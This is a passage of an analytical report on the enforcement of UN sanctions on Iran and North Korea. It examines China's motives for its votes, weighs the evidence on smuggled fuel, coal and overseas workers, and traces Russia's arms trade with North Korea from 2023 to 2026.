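Even so, Gulf oil was probably not the only reason China voted for sanctions. China declined an American suggestion of a larger Saudi quota, partly because it did not want to rely on supplies that gave Washington leverage. Ynet's *Saudi plays down oil incentive for China on Iran sanctions* reported that Saudi Arabia's foreign minister said China needed no prompting, although he was unlikely to admit to a bargain. Garver allows that China may have been diversifying its oil suppliers simply because war or sanctions could interrupt Iranian deliveries.

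The evidence that the threat of war swayed China is also mixed, and most of the testimony that it did comes from the people who made the threats. In the autumn of 2009 Jeffrey Bader and a White House colleague, Dennis Ross, told Chinese leaders that the United States could not stop Israel from attacking Iran. Benhorin's *US warned China that Israel could attack Iran* reports that the warning made Beijing reconsider, but the Crisis Group's interviews in Beijing suggest that the Chinese did not believe it. An Israeli delegation followed in February 2010. In a New York Times report quoted by rabble.ca, one Israeli official said the Chinese "really sat up in their chairs" when they heard what a strike would do to their oil supplies.

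China's stated preference for diplomacy is the weakest explanation for its vote. In May 2010, Brazil and Turkey reached a fuel-swap deal with Iran, the kind of arrangement China had been urging for months. Yet the permanent members had an agreed sanctions draft a day later, as RSIS (2010) pointed out. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, welcomed the deal but still voted for the sanctions.

Fear of isolation better explains China's vote for sanctions on Iran in 2010. By early that year Russia had moved towards the Western position, which left China at risk of opposing sanctions alone. China had cast only six vetoes since taking its seat in 1971, three of them alongside Moscow. In February the Crisis Group correctly predicted that China would delay and weaken a resolution but would not side with Iran at the expense of its relations with the United States.

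China may also not have had a single motive. Garver's preferred explanation was that different parts of a fragmented government pursued different policies. He thought that some in the armed forces probably did favour deceiving Washington while helping Iran to get a bomb. The Crisis Group likewise found that state oil companies backed the officials who were least worried about Iran's programme.

### Sanctions as a way to talks

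Chinese and Russian diplomats explain their conduct differently. They say sanctions exist to bring a government to the negotiating table, so the pressure should stop short of crippling it and should ease when it gives ground. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) records that Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said sanctions must be balanced and proportional, and that Li called the new resolution an attempt to bring Iran back to talks. Russia's Foreign Ministry said sanctions alone were unlikely to solve the problem. In 2022, Russia's deputy ambassador likewise called the use of sanctions as a punitive tool unacceptable (*Explanation of vote by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva*).

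China insisted that the Iran resolutions state how the sanctions would end, and the Council promised to suspend them if Iran suspended enrichment. The North Korea resolutions contain only a general promise to review the sanctions in light of the country's compliance.

This difference mattered in 2018, when North Korea paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests and Kim met President Trump in Singapore. The United States cancelled some military exercises with South Korea, but the UN sanctions stayed the same. China and Russia later proposed a resolution to ease them. In May 2022 China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Council that North Korea had taken steps to de-escalate and that Washington had not reciprocated under the principle of "action for action" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*, 2022).

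Zhang had a point, whether or not China was acting in good faith. A government that gets no relief for stopping its tests has less reason to stop them again. The Council could have offered relief that was as easy to reverse as the pause in testing, such as a higher fuel cap for as long as the pause lasted. That would have addressed the usual objection, which is that North Korea had given up no weapons and the Council would have given up its leverage for a pause that could end in a day.

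The argument works much less well for the later veto, which Zhang was explaining. By American count, North Korea had launched 23 ballistic missiles since the start of 2022, including six intercontinental ones, and in resolution 2397 the Council had committed itself to further measures after another intercontinental launch. Thirteen members voted for new sanctions, but China and Russia voted against them and offered a statement instead. "Action for action" should mean more pressure when the target escalates as well as less when it holds back, but China applied only the second part.

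The forestalling explanation fits both periods better. In 2017 China had reason to fear an American attack and voted for four rounds of sanctions. By 2022 that fear had receded and China's relations with Kim had recovered, so it had less to lose from a veto. Its disputes with Washington on other subjects had also grown, and Zhang mentioned some of them in his speech.

Russia's objection to sanctions without an end date has been consistent. It asked for time limits in 2006, long before it needed North Korean shells and soldiers. Twenty years later, its deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, was still calling for a review of the "open-ended" sanctions, according to Vedomosti's *МИД РФ* (2026). Time limits would also suit Russia because it could veto any renewal.

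### When does a power keep enforcing?

All these motives fit into one condition. A power keeps enforcing a measure as long as

H × r + P > G

- **H** is the harm the power expects to suffer from the banned programme if nobody restrains it. This includes harm from other countries' reactions, such as a war or an arms race.
- **r** is the share of that harm, from 0 to 1, which the power's own enforcement removes, given what everyone else is doing.
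- **P** is the penalty it expects for defecting: sanctions on its banks, lost favours, diplomatic isolation.
- **G** is what it gains by defecting. Trade belongs here, and so does any danger it avoids by letting goods through.

In an example with invented numbers, a country's neighbour is building a bomb. The country puts the harm from the bomb at 100 and the harm from the neighbour's collapse at 600, and it expects a penalty of 5 for defecting. Tighter sanctions restrain the programme more, but they also reduce trade more and make a collapse more likely.

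| Sanctions | Harm removed (H × r) | Plus penalty (P) | Trade regained by defecting | Collapse risk avoided | Total gain (G) | Enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 × 0.15 = 15 | 20 | 6 | 1% of 600 = 6 | 12 | Yes |
| Medium | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | 35 | 10 | 3% of 600 = 18 | 28 | Yes |
| Severe | 100 × 0.50 = 50 | 55 | 15 | 10% of 600 = 60 | 75 | No |

The neighbour will not enforce the severe sanctions, which do the most to stop the bomb, even if its government sincerely supports non-proliferation. To change its mind, the other powers would have to raise the penalty from 5 to more than 25, or make a collapse less frightening, for example by promising to keep their troops away from its border. The "four nos" were a promise of that kind.

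This limits how much pressure sanctions can apply. Rulers who believe nuclear weapons protect them will give them up only if keeping them looks more dangerous, so sanctions must threaten their hold on power. But sanctions that severe also sharply raise the risk of collapse. Wang (2018) describes China's leverage over North Korea as substantial but probably "one-shot", because by using it to force disarmament, Beijing would risk losing its only treaty ally and strengthening the United States. North Korea's leaders can work this out too, and if they expect China to relent before they have to choose between the bomb and their own survival, even moderate sanctions will influence them less.

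The terms look different for Iran, whose collapse would not send refugees into China. The cap on sanctions came instead from oil and a low estimate of the danger. Chatham House's *The Israel–Iran ceasefire is a relief for China* (2025) suggests that much of the harm China expects from an Iranian bomb would come from other governments, through a regional arms race and renewed American and Israeli strikes. A power in that position can reduce the harm by restraining Washington as well as Iran, which may be why China and Russia fought so hard over the clauses on force. China also thinks it has limited influence over Iran. A Chinese expert quoted in The New York Times' *Why China won't push for Iran to accept terms* said that China had no way to force Iran to give up its nuclear programme. When r is close to zero, only the penalty deters a power from defecting.

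That penalty is much larger for a veto than for lax enforcement, because a veto is public. If a customs officer lets a shipment of coal through, the lapse is hard to detect, and his government can call it an oversight.

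## How strictly has China enforced the sanctions on North Korea?

China's Foreign Ministry and UN ambassador have said that China implements the sanctions, according to the Indian news site Udayavani. No outside inspectors work at Chinese ports or on the land border with North Korea, so other governments cannot check this directly. They infer how strictly China enforces the sanctions from five kinds of evidence, each of which is incomplete.

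| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese customs statistics | Declared trade, by month and product | Smuggled goods, the wages of workers abroad and nearly all crude oil |
| Other countries' trade statistics | Declared trade with everyone else | Undeclared trade; clerks also enter wrong country codes |
| Satellite images | Lorries at border crossings, coal and ships in port | The contents of a lorry or tanker |
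| Ship tracking | Routes of ships that broadcast their position | Ships that switch off or falsify the signal |
| Prices and exchange rates inside North Korea | Shortages and gluts | The reason a price moved |

The largest gap in the published data is on crude oil. Resolution 2397 allows North Korea to import 4 million barrels a year, and most of its crude comes from China through a pipeline under the Yalu River. Chinese customs statistics have listed almost none of these sales since 2014, so they can't show whether China stays within the limit.

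Economists normally check one country's trade figures against its partner's, but North Korea publishes none. Figures from third countries help only a little. In 2022 the UN Panel of Experts found that wrong country codes and differing readings of the resolutions were distorting the little trade that remained.

Satellite images give a better idea of volume. AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) reported that images from late November 2026 showed dozens of heavy lorries and containers near the New Yalu Bridge, which had opened in October after standing idle for 12 years. The images cannot show whether a lorry carries flour or machine tools.

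Prices can reveal shortages that satellite images miss. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019) treated steady petrol and diesel prices in North Korea as a sign that the country was not short of fuel, despite the cap on fuel imports. Exchange rates are harder to interpret, because a currency can fall when trade recovers as well as when sanctions hurt. South Korea's central bank, quoted by AsiaOne, attributes much of the North Korean currency's recent fall to a recovery in imports from China, which traders had to pay for in foreign currency.

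### What China buys from North Korea

The Council aimed its 2016 and 2017 bans mainly at North Korea's exports, so the most useful measure of China's enforcement is its imports from the country. These were worth roughly $2.5 billion a year in the mid-2010s. They fell from $145.8 million in September 2017 to $90.75 million in October, the lowest monthly total in records going back to January 2014, according to FXStreet's *China's trade with North Korea sinks in October after UN sanctions*. In all of 2018, China imported only about $200 million.

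| Period | Declared Chinese imports from North Korea | Border |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to September 2017 | More than $90 million every month | Open |
| October 2017 | $90.75 million | Open |
| 2018 | About $17 million a month on average | Open |
| October 2021 | $2 million | Largely shut |
| April 2026 | $73.5 million | Open to freight |
| January to October 2026 | A little over $50 million a month on average | Open to freight |

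Two different events produced the low figures in the middle of the table. Strict enforcement should cut trade in banned goods much more than trade in permitted ones, while a closed border should cut both. The 2018 figures are consistent with sanctions enforcement. The border was open that year, and Chinese imports from North Korea, which had consisted largely of newly banned goods such as coal, textiles and seafood, fell by almost 90%. Chinese exports to North Korea, many of them still legal, fell by only about a third.

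North Korea shut its border in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and its controls severely limited both legal and illegal trade (UN Panel of Experts, 2021). KEI's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion* reports that the fuel sales China declared to the sanctions committee fell from 22,739 tonnes in 2019 to just over 5,000 in 2020. Fuel smuggling took longer to fall. According to the UN Panel of Experts (2020), 43 countries estimated that deliveries had already far exceeded the yearly cap by the end of May 2020. Illegal deliveries then dropped sharply in 2021. China bought $2 million of goods from North Korea in October 2021, according to NK News' *After months of promising gains, North Korea-China trade stumbles in October*. This low figure therefore reflects North Korea's quarantine and is almost no evidence of how strictly China enforced the sanctions.

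Trade began to recover in the second half of 2022. Ji (2026), in *Tungsten and eyelashes*, reported that by April 2026 Chinese imports from North Korea had reached their highest level since late 2017, and that tungsten ore and hair products such as wigs and false eyelashes made up around 60% of them. Imports that month were still lower than in any month from January 2014 to October 2017. North Korean exports to China rose 54.1% in the first half of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

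The recent growth in total trade between China and North Korea is a recovery from the pandemic, and most of the losses of 2017 and 2018 remain. Trade reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, so the year should easily pass the $2.79 billion of 2019, but full sanctions were already in place in 2019. Nearly $2 billion of the 2026 total consists of Chinese sales to North Korea. Monthly totals also fluctuate. They rose from $238 million in August to $299 million in September, according to *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening* (Sokolin, 2026), and then slumped in October, the month the new bridge opened.

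### How much fuel gets past the cap?

Other governments have tried hardest to put a number on smuggled fuel. Satellites and tracking signals can show a tanker at Nampo, North Korea's main oil port, and shipping registers give its capacity. None of them shows how full it was, so analysts have to assume a figure:

fuel delivered = number of deliveries × capacity of each tanker × share of capacity filled

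In June 2019 the United States, supported by 25 other countries, told the 1718 Committee that tankers had made 70 deliveries between 1 January and 23 April. If fully laden, the tankers would have brought in 1.093 million barrels. "Fully laden" seems to mean filled to 90% of capacity, the upper assumption in the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020). If so, the tankers' combined capacity across the 70 deliveries was about 1.21 million barrels, or some 17,350 per delivery.

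By then, China and Russia had together reported legal sales of 23,169 tonnes. At the Panel's rate of 7.62 barrels per tonne, this adds 177,000 barrels, which also count towards the yearly cap of 500,000.

| Assumed fill | Tanker deliveries (barrels) | With reported sales added | Share of the yearly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 304,000 | 480,000 | 96% |
| 33% | 401,000 | 577,000 | 115% |
| 50% | 607,000 | 784,000 | 157% |
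| 60% | 729,000 | 905,000 | 181% |
| 90% | 1,093,000 | 1,270,000 | 254% |

The American submission estimated deliveries for tankers that were one third full, half full and completely full. One third was the lowest case because a smaller cargo would probably not cover the cost of the voyage. Tankers only 27% full would have been enough for North Korea to pass the cap with eight months of the year left. By the end of October, the same method put deliveries at almost three times the cap if the tankers were one third full and almost eight times if they were completely full.

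The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, assumed the tankers were 70% full, because tankers that take on fuel from another ship at sea tend to carry less than those sailing directly from a foreign port. It estimated deliveries of 7,410 barrels a day in 2018 and 10,156 in 2019, or roughly five and seven times the cap.

Some later estimates were much less reliable. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* reports that 52 countries identified 45 deliveries from January to August 2022, which the Panel's report put at nearly 800,000 barrels. Judging by the size of the tankers in other submissions, that figure seems to assume the tankers were about 90% full. If they were 60% full, the same deliveries come to roughly 530,000 barrels, barely over the cap. At 33%, they come to about 290,000, well under the cap unless reported sales make up the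 difference.

The 2021 figure is weaker still. NK Pro's *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports* reports that fifty countries endorsed a finding that North Korea had imported at least 525,000 barrels that year, against some 38,000 officially reported. The finding apparently rested on the 18 deliveries in Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*. Those deliveries came to 323,000 barrels even if the tankers were 90% full, and the total passed the cap only if tankers still waiting to unload were counted.

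China and Russia have never accepted the method. In 2018 Russia, backed by China, held up an American request to declare the cap broken and asked for more information on "every single case", according to the South China Morning Post. The two countries blocked a second request in 2019. Russia said a decision was premature and that it was still considering the results of the "computer modelling", while China said it needed more evidence. The number of countries calling for action grew from 26 in 2019 to 55 in the Panel's last report, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), but the committee never declared the cap broken.

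The objection has some merit for 2021 and 2022, because the conclusion for those years depends on how full the tankers were, and nobody measured that. It is much weaker for 2019, when the average tanker would have had to sail almost three-quarters empty for the objection to hold.

Port authorities can also supply some of the missing information. In February 2019 the tanker Viet Tin 01 left Singapore with papers for Ulsan, in South Korea. Its tracking signal listed Nampo, in North Korea, as the next port, changed to Kaohsiung, in Taiwan, an hour later, and was off for most of the voyage. The ship unloaded at Nampo on or about 26 February. Singapore told the Panel that the cargo was 5,108 barrels. A company in the Chinese province of Fujian had chartered the ship, so China could have collected some evidence itself by questioning the company. This makes its requests for more evidence hard to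 take at face value.

The oil estimate shows that the cap failed, but it does not directly measure Chinese enforcement. The fuel on a given tanker may have left Singapore on a ship flying the flag of Sierra Leone and been transferred to another ship in the East China Sea. The estimate implicates China only in cases that involve a Chinese company, port or stretch of coast.

### Coal off the Chinese coast

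Evidence on coal points to China more directly. One government told the Panel that North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth an estimated $370 million, between January and August 2019, despite the total ban of August 2017. A photograph showed several North Korean ships loaded with coal at anchor near the Chinese port of Lianyungang. The Panel also suspected a Vietnamese-flagged ship of repeatedly taking North Korean coal to the Chinese port of Qisha. When the Panel asked about that ship, China replied that the information seriously lacked accuracy, according to Udayavani.

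If the estimate is roughly right and most of the coal went to China, China enforced the sanctions less strictly than its customs figures suggest. Eight months of smuggled coal would have been worth more than all the imports from North Korea that China declared in 2019, which were again about $200 million. At that rate, coal would have added some $555 million over the full year, bringing the total to about $750 million. The sanctions would still have reduced North Korea's sales to China by around 70% from their mid-2010s level, compared with around 90% in the official figures.

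Some smuggling ships painted over their names and registration numbers, and in March 2019 one vessel broadcast a fishing boat's signal next to a blacklisted tanker that had just transferred fuel. Smugglers were not always this careful, and a coal ship anchored outside a large port is much easier to see. 38 North's *Takeaways From the UN Panel of Experts Report* (2020) concluded that the Chinese were by then comfortable violating the sanctions "with only the thinnest veneer of deniability".

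South Korea's intelligence service estimated that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025, according to an opposition member of parliament quoted in The Korea Times (2026). This is about a quarter of the 2019 rate, but the two figures come from different governments and the 2025 total covers all buyers, not just China, so the comparison does not establish that China cracked down.

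Investigators now combine several methods to identify individual ships. The *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability*, published by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), names five vessels involved in exporting North Korean coal and iron ore, citing images of the ships, reconstructed voyages, port calls and manipulated tracking signals. In December 2025, the United States asked the 1718 Committee to blacklist seven other ships, but China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until mid-June, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

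### North Korean workers in China

The deadline for sending North Korean workers home passed in December 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates that China still hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of them. It reports that 10,000 to 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025, and that about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. North Korea's government keeps 80% to 90% of what its workers abroad earn.

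The MSMT used information from its 11 member governments and from published material. It gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings and printed any substantive new information they sent back. It says it could not independently verify every press report it relied on.

Most of the uncertainty in its worldwide total comes from China. The range of 35,600 to 101,280 workers appears to be the sum of the lowest and highest estimates for each country, and China accounts for 50,000 of the 65,680-worker difference. China publishes no count. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea’s overseas workers fund the regime* describes how some employers now spread small groups across dozens of workplaces instead of putting hundreds into one factory, which makes workers harder to count. Arrivals and departures during the period add to the uncertainty.

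The MSMT's figure for earnings, $450 million to $800 million in 2025, is also hard to reproduce from its other numbers. If the low earnings figure goes with the low number of workers, and the high with the high, earnings come to between $7,900 and $12,600 per worker. But the MSMT estimates wages of only $7,500 a year in Russia, where pay can be several times higher than in China. A few thousand computer specialists, who may earn up to $10,000 a month, could explain the difference.

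New arrivals are better evidence of Chinese policy than the total number of workers. Someone who has worked in a factory since 2018 may still be there only because nobody made them leave, but anyone who arrived in 2025 had to pass Chinese border control more than five years after the deadline. Arrivals may have increased since then. Daily NK, a news outlet that relies on anonymous sources inside North Korea, reported around 10,000 in one month in the summer of 2026. That figure rests on one source and does not fit well with the outlet's own report in April, which called the crossing of about 1,000 workers an unprecedented resumption, although by the MSMT's count thousands had come the year before.

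China seems to have wanted fewer North Korean workers for a time. In Reuters' *Signs of rare unrest among North Korean workers in China*, researchers said that Beijing wanted to send workers home to comply with the UN resolutions and avoid defections, while Pyongyang wanted to keep them in China. Later in 2024, there were reports that China had demanded the return of all of them. Beijing called this fiction, according to Asia Business Daily's *China dismisses allegations of demanding all North Korean workers' return as "fiction"*, even though resolution 2397 requires their return.

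All 11 members of the MSMT are parties to the dispute, since they support the sanctions and want China to enforce them. South Korea and Japan are also within range of North Korea's missiles. *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (Hou, 2026) reported that North Korea rejected the findings and called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group". The members' interest does not make the numbers wrong, and a group trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to have published a lower bound of 20,000.

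But the MSMT lacks a safeguard that the UN panel had. Chinese and Russian experts sat on the panel and could object to a finding before it was published. The panel's 2020 report records that a couple of its experts disputed the conversion from tonnes to barrels. Nobody in the MSMT has a similar reason to argue for a lower estimate.

### What Beijing polices and what it tolerates

China's trade with North Korea can grow without an increase in sanctions violations. China sent North Korea 47,900 tonnes of wheat flour in the first ten months of 2026, up 40% on the year before, and the resolutions allow all of it. They also allow the fabrics and soybean oil that led Chinese sales in October, according to Sokolin (2026), in *Fabrics and human wigs drive North Korea-China trade in October*. They do not ban wigs or tungsten ore either.

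Some probable violations appear in China's own statistics. *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August* (Sokolin and Hou, 2026) lists "likely sanctioned leisure goods" among the products that dominated that month's trade. Recent visitors to Pyongyang say Chinese cars and smartphones are everywhere, although resolution 2397 bans sales of vehicles, machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea.

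Legal trade aside, China's enforcement seems to have followed its policy towards Pyongyang. It was strictest in late 2017 and 2018. The figures for that period are China's own, so they do not rely on claims by its rivals. In March 2019, a year after Xi and Kim had repaired their relations, the UN Panel of Experts reported a "massive increase" in illegal transfers of fuel and coal at sea. North Korean workers went home while relations were cooler and began arriving again as relations improved.

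China may also miss some violations, such as a small boat taking on fuel at dawn, because it cannot watch its whole coast and border. That does not explain the coal ships at anchor near Lianyungang, or the brokers who were openly advertising North Korean workers in September 2026 on WeChat, which Chinese censors watch closely.

Beijing has been more careful about what it declares. UN members reported selling North Korea 483,139 barrels of refined fuel in 2025, or 96.6% of the cap, according to the Miami Herald. Russia has reported nothing since early 2024, so nearly all of this fuel was presumably Chinese, and it would be almost three times what China reported in 2019. The reported sales left room under the cap for only about 17,000 more barrels, or roughly one tanker, from all suppliers combined. South Korean intelligence believes that China and Russia together actually delivered more than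 seven times the cap.

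## How did Russia come to break the North Korea sanctions it voted for?

From 2023 the Russian state itself obtained weapons from North Korea, including several million shells, although Russia had voted for every clause that forbids the trade. China could usually present its breaches as oversights, but Russia's are harder to excuse because a government can't receive that many shells by accident.

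### From the invasion of Ukraine to a treaty

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 but did not turn to North Korea for large amounts of ammunition until the following year. *Strategic Opportunism*, a study by the Polish research institute PISM, attributes the change to Russia's lack of success at the front and shrinking ammunition stocks. In July 2023 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, travelled to Pyongyang, the first such visit since 1991. Kim Jong Un met President Putin in Russia that September. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team dates the first ammunition deliveries to the start of that month.

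In June 2024 Putin went to Pyongyang, and Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty that includes a mutual defence pact. North Korean soldiers began arriving in Russia by early October, wearing Russian uniforms, and fought in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian forces had entered in August. Both governments at first denied the deployment. Russia admitted it on 26 April 2025 and North Korea two days later, according to Babel's *North Korea to send over 20 000 workers to Russian drone factory*.

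North Korea justified the deployment by citing the treaty. The treaty does not help Russia legally, because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty.

### The veto of March 2024

The UN Panel of Experts had started to investigate the arms shipments, and its report of 7 March 2024 described several of the Russian ships involved. Later that month Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia's veto was enough to end the panel, so China could abstain without being responsible for ending it.

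The MSMT's members say Russia wanted to escape scrutiny. They are Russia's opponents, but the timing supports their claim. Russia may also have hoped to trade the panel's renewal for a time limit on the sanctions, but its veto ended only the panel's monitoring and left the sanctions in place.

In April, before the panel closed, three of its experts visited Ukraine. They told the 1718 Committee that a missile that hit Kharkiv in January came from North Korea's Hwasong-11 series, according to press reports cited by the MSMT.

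In October 2024, eleven countries founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), citing Russia's veto of the expert panel's renewal as their reason. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new group has no Russian member, whereas the panel had included a Russian expert. The change probably still suited Russia, because some Council members feel that the MSMT lacks the authority of a Council-mandated body, according to Security Council Report, and the 1718 Committee has no duty to act on its findings.

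### What North Korea sent

The MSMT devoted its first report, in May 2025, to North Korea's arms trade with Russia. Each of the main totals comes from a single member government, which the report does not name. Other evidence shows that the deliveries took place but does not confirm their size.

| Sent to Russia | Total given by one MSMT government | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shells and rockets | Up to 9 million in 49 shipments, January to mid-December 2024 | Images of ships and containers; North Korean ammunition found in Ukraine; a lower independent estimate |
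| Ballistic missiles | At least 100 in 2024 | Wreckage of at least five |
| Troops | More than 11,000 in late 2024; over 3,000 more by March 2025 | Images of Russian bases; admissions by both governments |
| Heavy artillery | Parts of three brigade sets, with more than 200 vehicles | A photograph of a 170 mm gun crossing Russia |

The figure for shells is the least certain. The Open Source Centre, a research group that works from public information, estimated that Russian ships delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025, or 210,000 to 290,000 a month. The government's figure is about 780,000 a month. Part of the gap may come from what each counted. The Centre's estimate covers 122 mm and 152 mm munitions, while the government's covers mixed ammunition, and the deliveries also included small 82 mm rounds.

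The rest may depend on guesses about how full the containers were, a problem that also affects estimates of smuggled fuel. The unnamed government counted more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods from September 2023 onwards. At 450 rounds per container, 20,000 containers would hold 9 million rounds, but at 250 they would hold 5 million. Four million is a safer minimum than nine million, and would still be an enormous breach of a total ban.

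Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined missile wreckage from Kharkiv in January 2024. It identified the missile as North Korean from the parts that steer the exhaust, the pattern of bolts around the igniter and Korean lettering on components. It later documented four more missiles, though five are too few to confirm a total of 100. One of the later four contained parts stamped "113", which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar, where 1912 is year 1. If so, Russia fired the missile within months of its manufacture and was using new production as well as any old stock.

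The admissions of April 2025 confirm that North Korean troops went, but not how many. The satellite images in the MSMT report show about 640 suspected North Korean soldiers at two Russian bases in October 2024, a small part of the estimated 11,000. Ukrainian military intelligence put the contingent at 8,500 in August 2026, including 400 drone operators, according to h.ua's *Близько 25 тисяч громадян КНДР працюють на російських дронових підприємствах* (2026), a Ukrainian press digest. A month earlier, President Zelenskyy had said that Russia was preparing to receive another 30,000, a forecast by one side in the war.

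Russia first moved the ammunition by rail, then mostly by ship from the North Korean port of Rajin. Moscow had protected the port's rail link with Russia in the 2017 negotiations. Many of the ships sailed for months with their tracking systems off. Missiles and launchers travelled mainly by rail or on Russian military aircraft.

### Which clauses did Russia break?

| Russia's conduct | Clause | Rule |
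|---|---|---|
| Obtaining shells and missiles | Resolution 1718, paragraph 8(b), widened by 1874, paragraph 9 | No state may obtain arms from North Korea |
| Supplying air defence equipment | 1718, paragraph 8(a), widened by 1874, paragraph 10, and 2270, paragraph 6 | No state may supply arms to North Korea |
| Training North Korean soldiers | 1718, paragraph 8(c), widened by 1874 and 2270 | No training or help related to arms |
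| Selling refined oil above the cap | 2397, paragraph 5 | 500,000 barrels a year from all suppliers together |
| Employing North Koreans | 2375, paragraph 17, and 2397, paragraph 8 | No work permits without the committee's approval; workers to go home by December 2019 |
| Allowing North Korean banks to use rouble accounts | 2270, paragraph 33 | No correspondent banking without the committee's approval |
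| Receiving blacklisted officials | 1718, paragraph 8(e) | No entry, with limited exceptions |

The MSMT bases its legal case about the North Korean troops on the training Russia gave them, in skills such as artillery, drone operation and trench clearing, rather than on their presence in Russia. One of the clearest sanctions violations came in August 2024, when Kim Jong Sik, a senior official of North Korea's munitions department who is under a UN travel ban, attended a military trade forum in Moscow.

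### What North Korea received

| Benefit | What is known | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Refined oil | North Korean tankers called 43 times at a terminal in Russia's Far East, March to October 2024 | They loaded more than a million barrels |
| Money for arms | One government reports rouble accounts, opened in November 2023 | The sums paid |
| Money from labour | Russia employs North Koreans in large numbers | Total wages |
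| Air defence and jamming equipment | One government reports at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft, drones and cruise missiles | The scale of other deliveries |
| Battlefield data on missiles | One government reports that Russia passed data back | That the data made the missiles more accurate |
| Help with satellites or long-range missiles | Putin offered help with satellites in September 2023 | Any transfer of technology |

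The Open Source Centre and the BBC estimated the oil deliveries from satellite images. Like the estimates of smuggled fuel, theirs depends on how much each tanker carried, but the deliveries would have broken the cap even if the estimate were far too high. Suppliers officially reported selling North Korea about 60% of the annual cap in 2024, which left room for 200,000 barrels. To stay within that, the tankers would have had to carry only a fifth of the estimated cargo. In 2018 Russia had demanded more information on every suspected delivery before it would declare the cap broken. It controls the terminal where these tankers loaded, so it could have supplied that information itself.

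Two blacklisted North Korean banks held rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, which shows how North Korea could be paid. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) doesn't put a price on the weapons, so its report doesn't show how much of the payment came in cash and how much in oil or equipment.

The missile data could matter more than the money, because it would directly improve a programme that the sanctions were meant to stop. North Korea had test-fired these missiles but, without Russia's data, had little way to learn how they performed against modern air defences. Ukrainian sources told Reuters in early 2025 that the missiles had become markedly more accurate. Russian data is a plausible reason, but newer production or more practised Russian crews could have had the same effect.

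The MSMT documented no transfer of Russian technology for nuclear weapons or intercontinental missiles. According to PISM, North Korea also wanted political support from Russia, including acceptance of its nuclear programme and help undermining the sanctions. Russia's 2024 veto helped undermine the sanctions, whether or not Russia had promised to do so.

### Workers, drones and a bridge

By the end of 2025 Russia hosted 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers, according to the MSMT. At the MSMT's average of $7,500 per worker, they earned $112 million to $225 million a year. If the North Korean government kept 80% to 90% of that, as it generally does with workers abroad, it received roughly $90 million to $200 million a year.

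Most North Korean workers enter Russia as students. Russia issued 36,413 visas to North Koreans in 2025, almost four times as many as in 2024, and 35,849 of these were for education, according to Vedomosti figures reported in UNITED24 Media's *North Korean Entries to Russia Surge to 36,413 in 2025*. These figures may overstate the number of workers, since one person can receive two visas and some holders may really study. The Insider, an independent Russian news site, found that the workers are officially doing practical training but work full-time. A student visa does not make their employment legal, because resolution 2397 applies to North Koreans who earn income abroad, whatever visa they hold.

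Global Rights Compliance, a legal group in The Hague, investigated one network of brokers by posing as employers. It found commissions of up to 150,000 roubles (a little under $2,000) per worker, 12-hour days with two days off a month, and North Korean embassy officials inspecting work sites, according to The Straits Times' *Moscow, Pyongyang back network sending workers to Russian factories, report says* (2026). One advertisement told employers that the workers would not "run away".

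Some North Koreans assemble attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in the Russian republic of Tatarstan. Two press reports, The Straits Times' *Russia taps North Korean workers to make drones under fake visas* (2026) and The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026), put up to 25,000 in drone production, citing the MSMT's September 2026 report. But the entry on Russia in that report's list of major findings confirms the drone work and gives only a total for all industries, 15,000 to 30,000 workers. A drone workforce of 25,000 would exceed the lower estimate and make up five-sixths of the higher one, leaving few people for the building sites and other factories where North Koreans also work.

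The same number had appeared more than a year earlier, in June 2025, when Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, reported that North Korea was considering sending up to 25,000 workers to Alabuga, according to The Kyiv Independent's *North Korea may send 25,000 workers to Russia*. The figure may therefore be a plan or an upper limit rather than the number of workers who came.

Ukrainian intelligence gave a figure of 12,000 North Korean workers, which 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025) considered more realistic. New prefabricated dormitories at Alabuga could hold up to 13,840 people, which fits 12,000 workers plus guards and technicians. Housing capacity does not confirm the figure, since one estimate of the wider expansion reached 41,000 places, for workers of any nationality. But 12,000 is the more plausible upper figure for drone work, although it comes from a government at war with Russia.

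A Russian court case has confirmed that at least one North Korean worked at the drone plant. Sokolin (2026) reported in *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* that the court convicted Kang Chol Hun of stealing a credit card and spending $133 with it, and that the case exposed his job at the plant.

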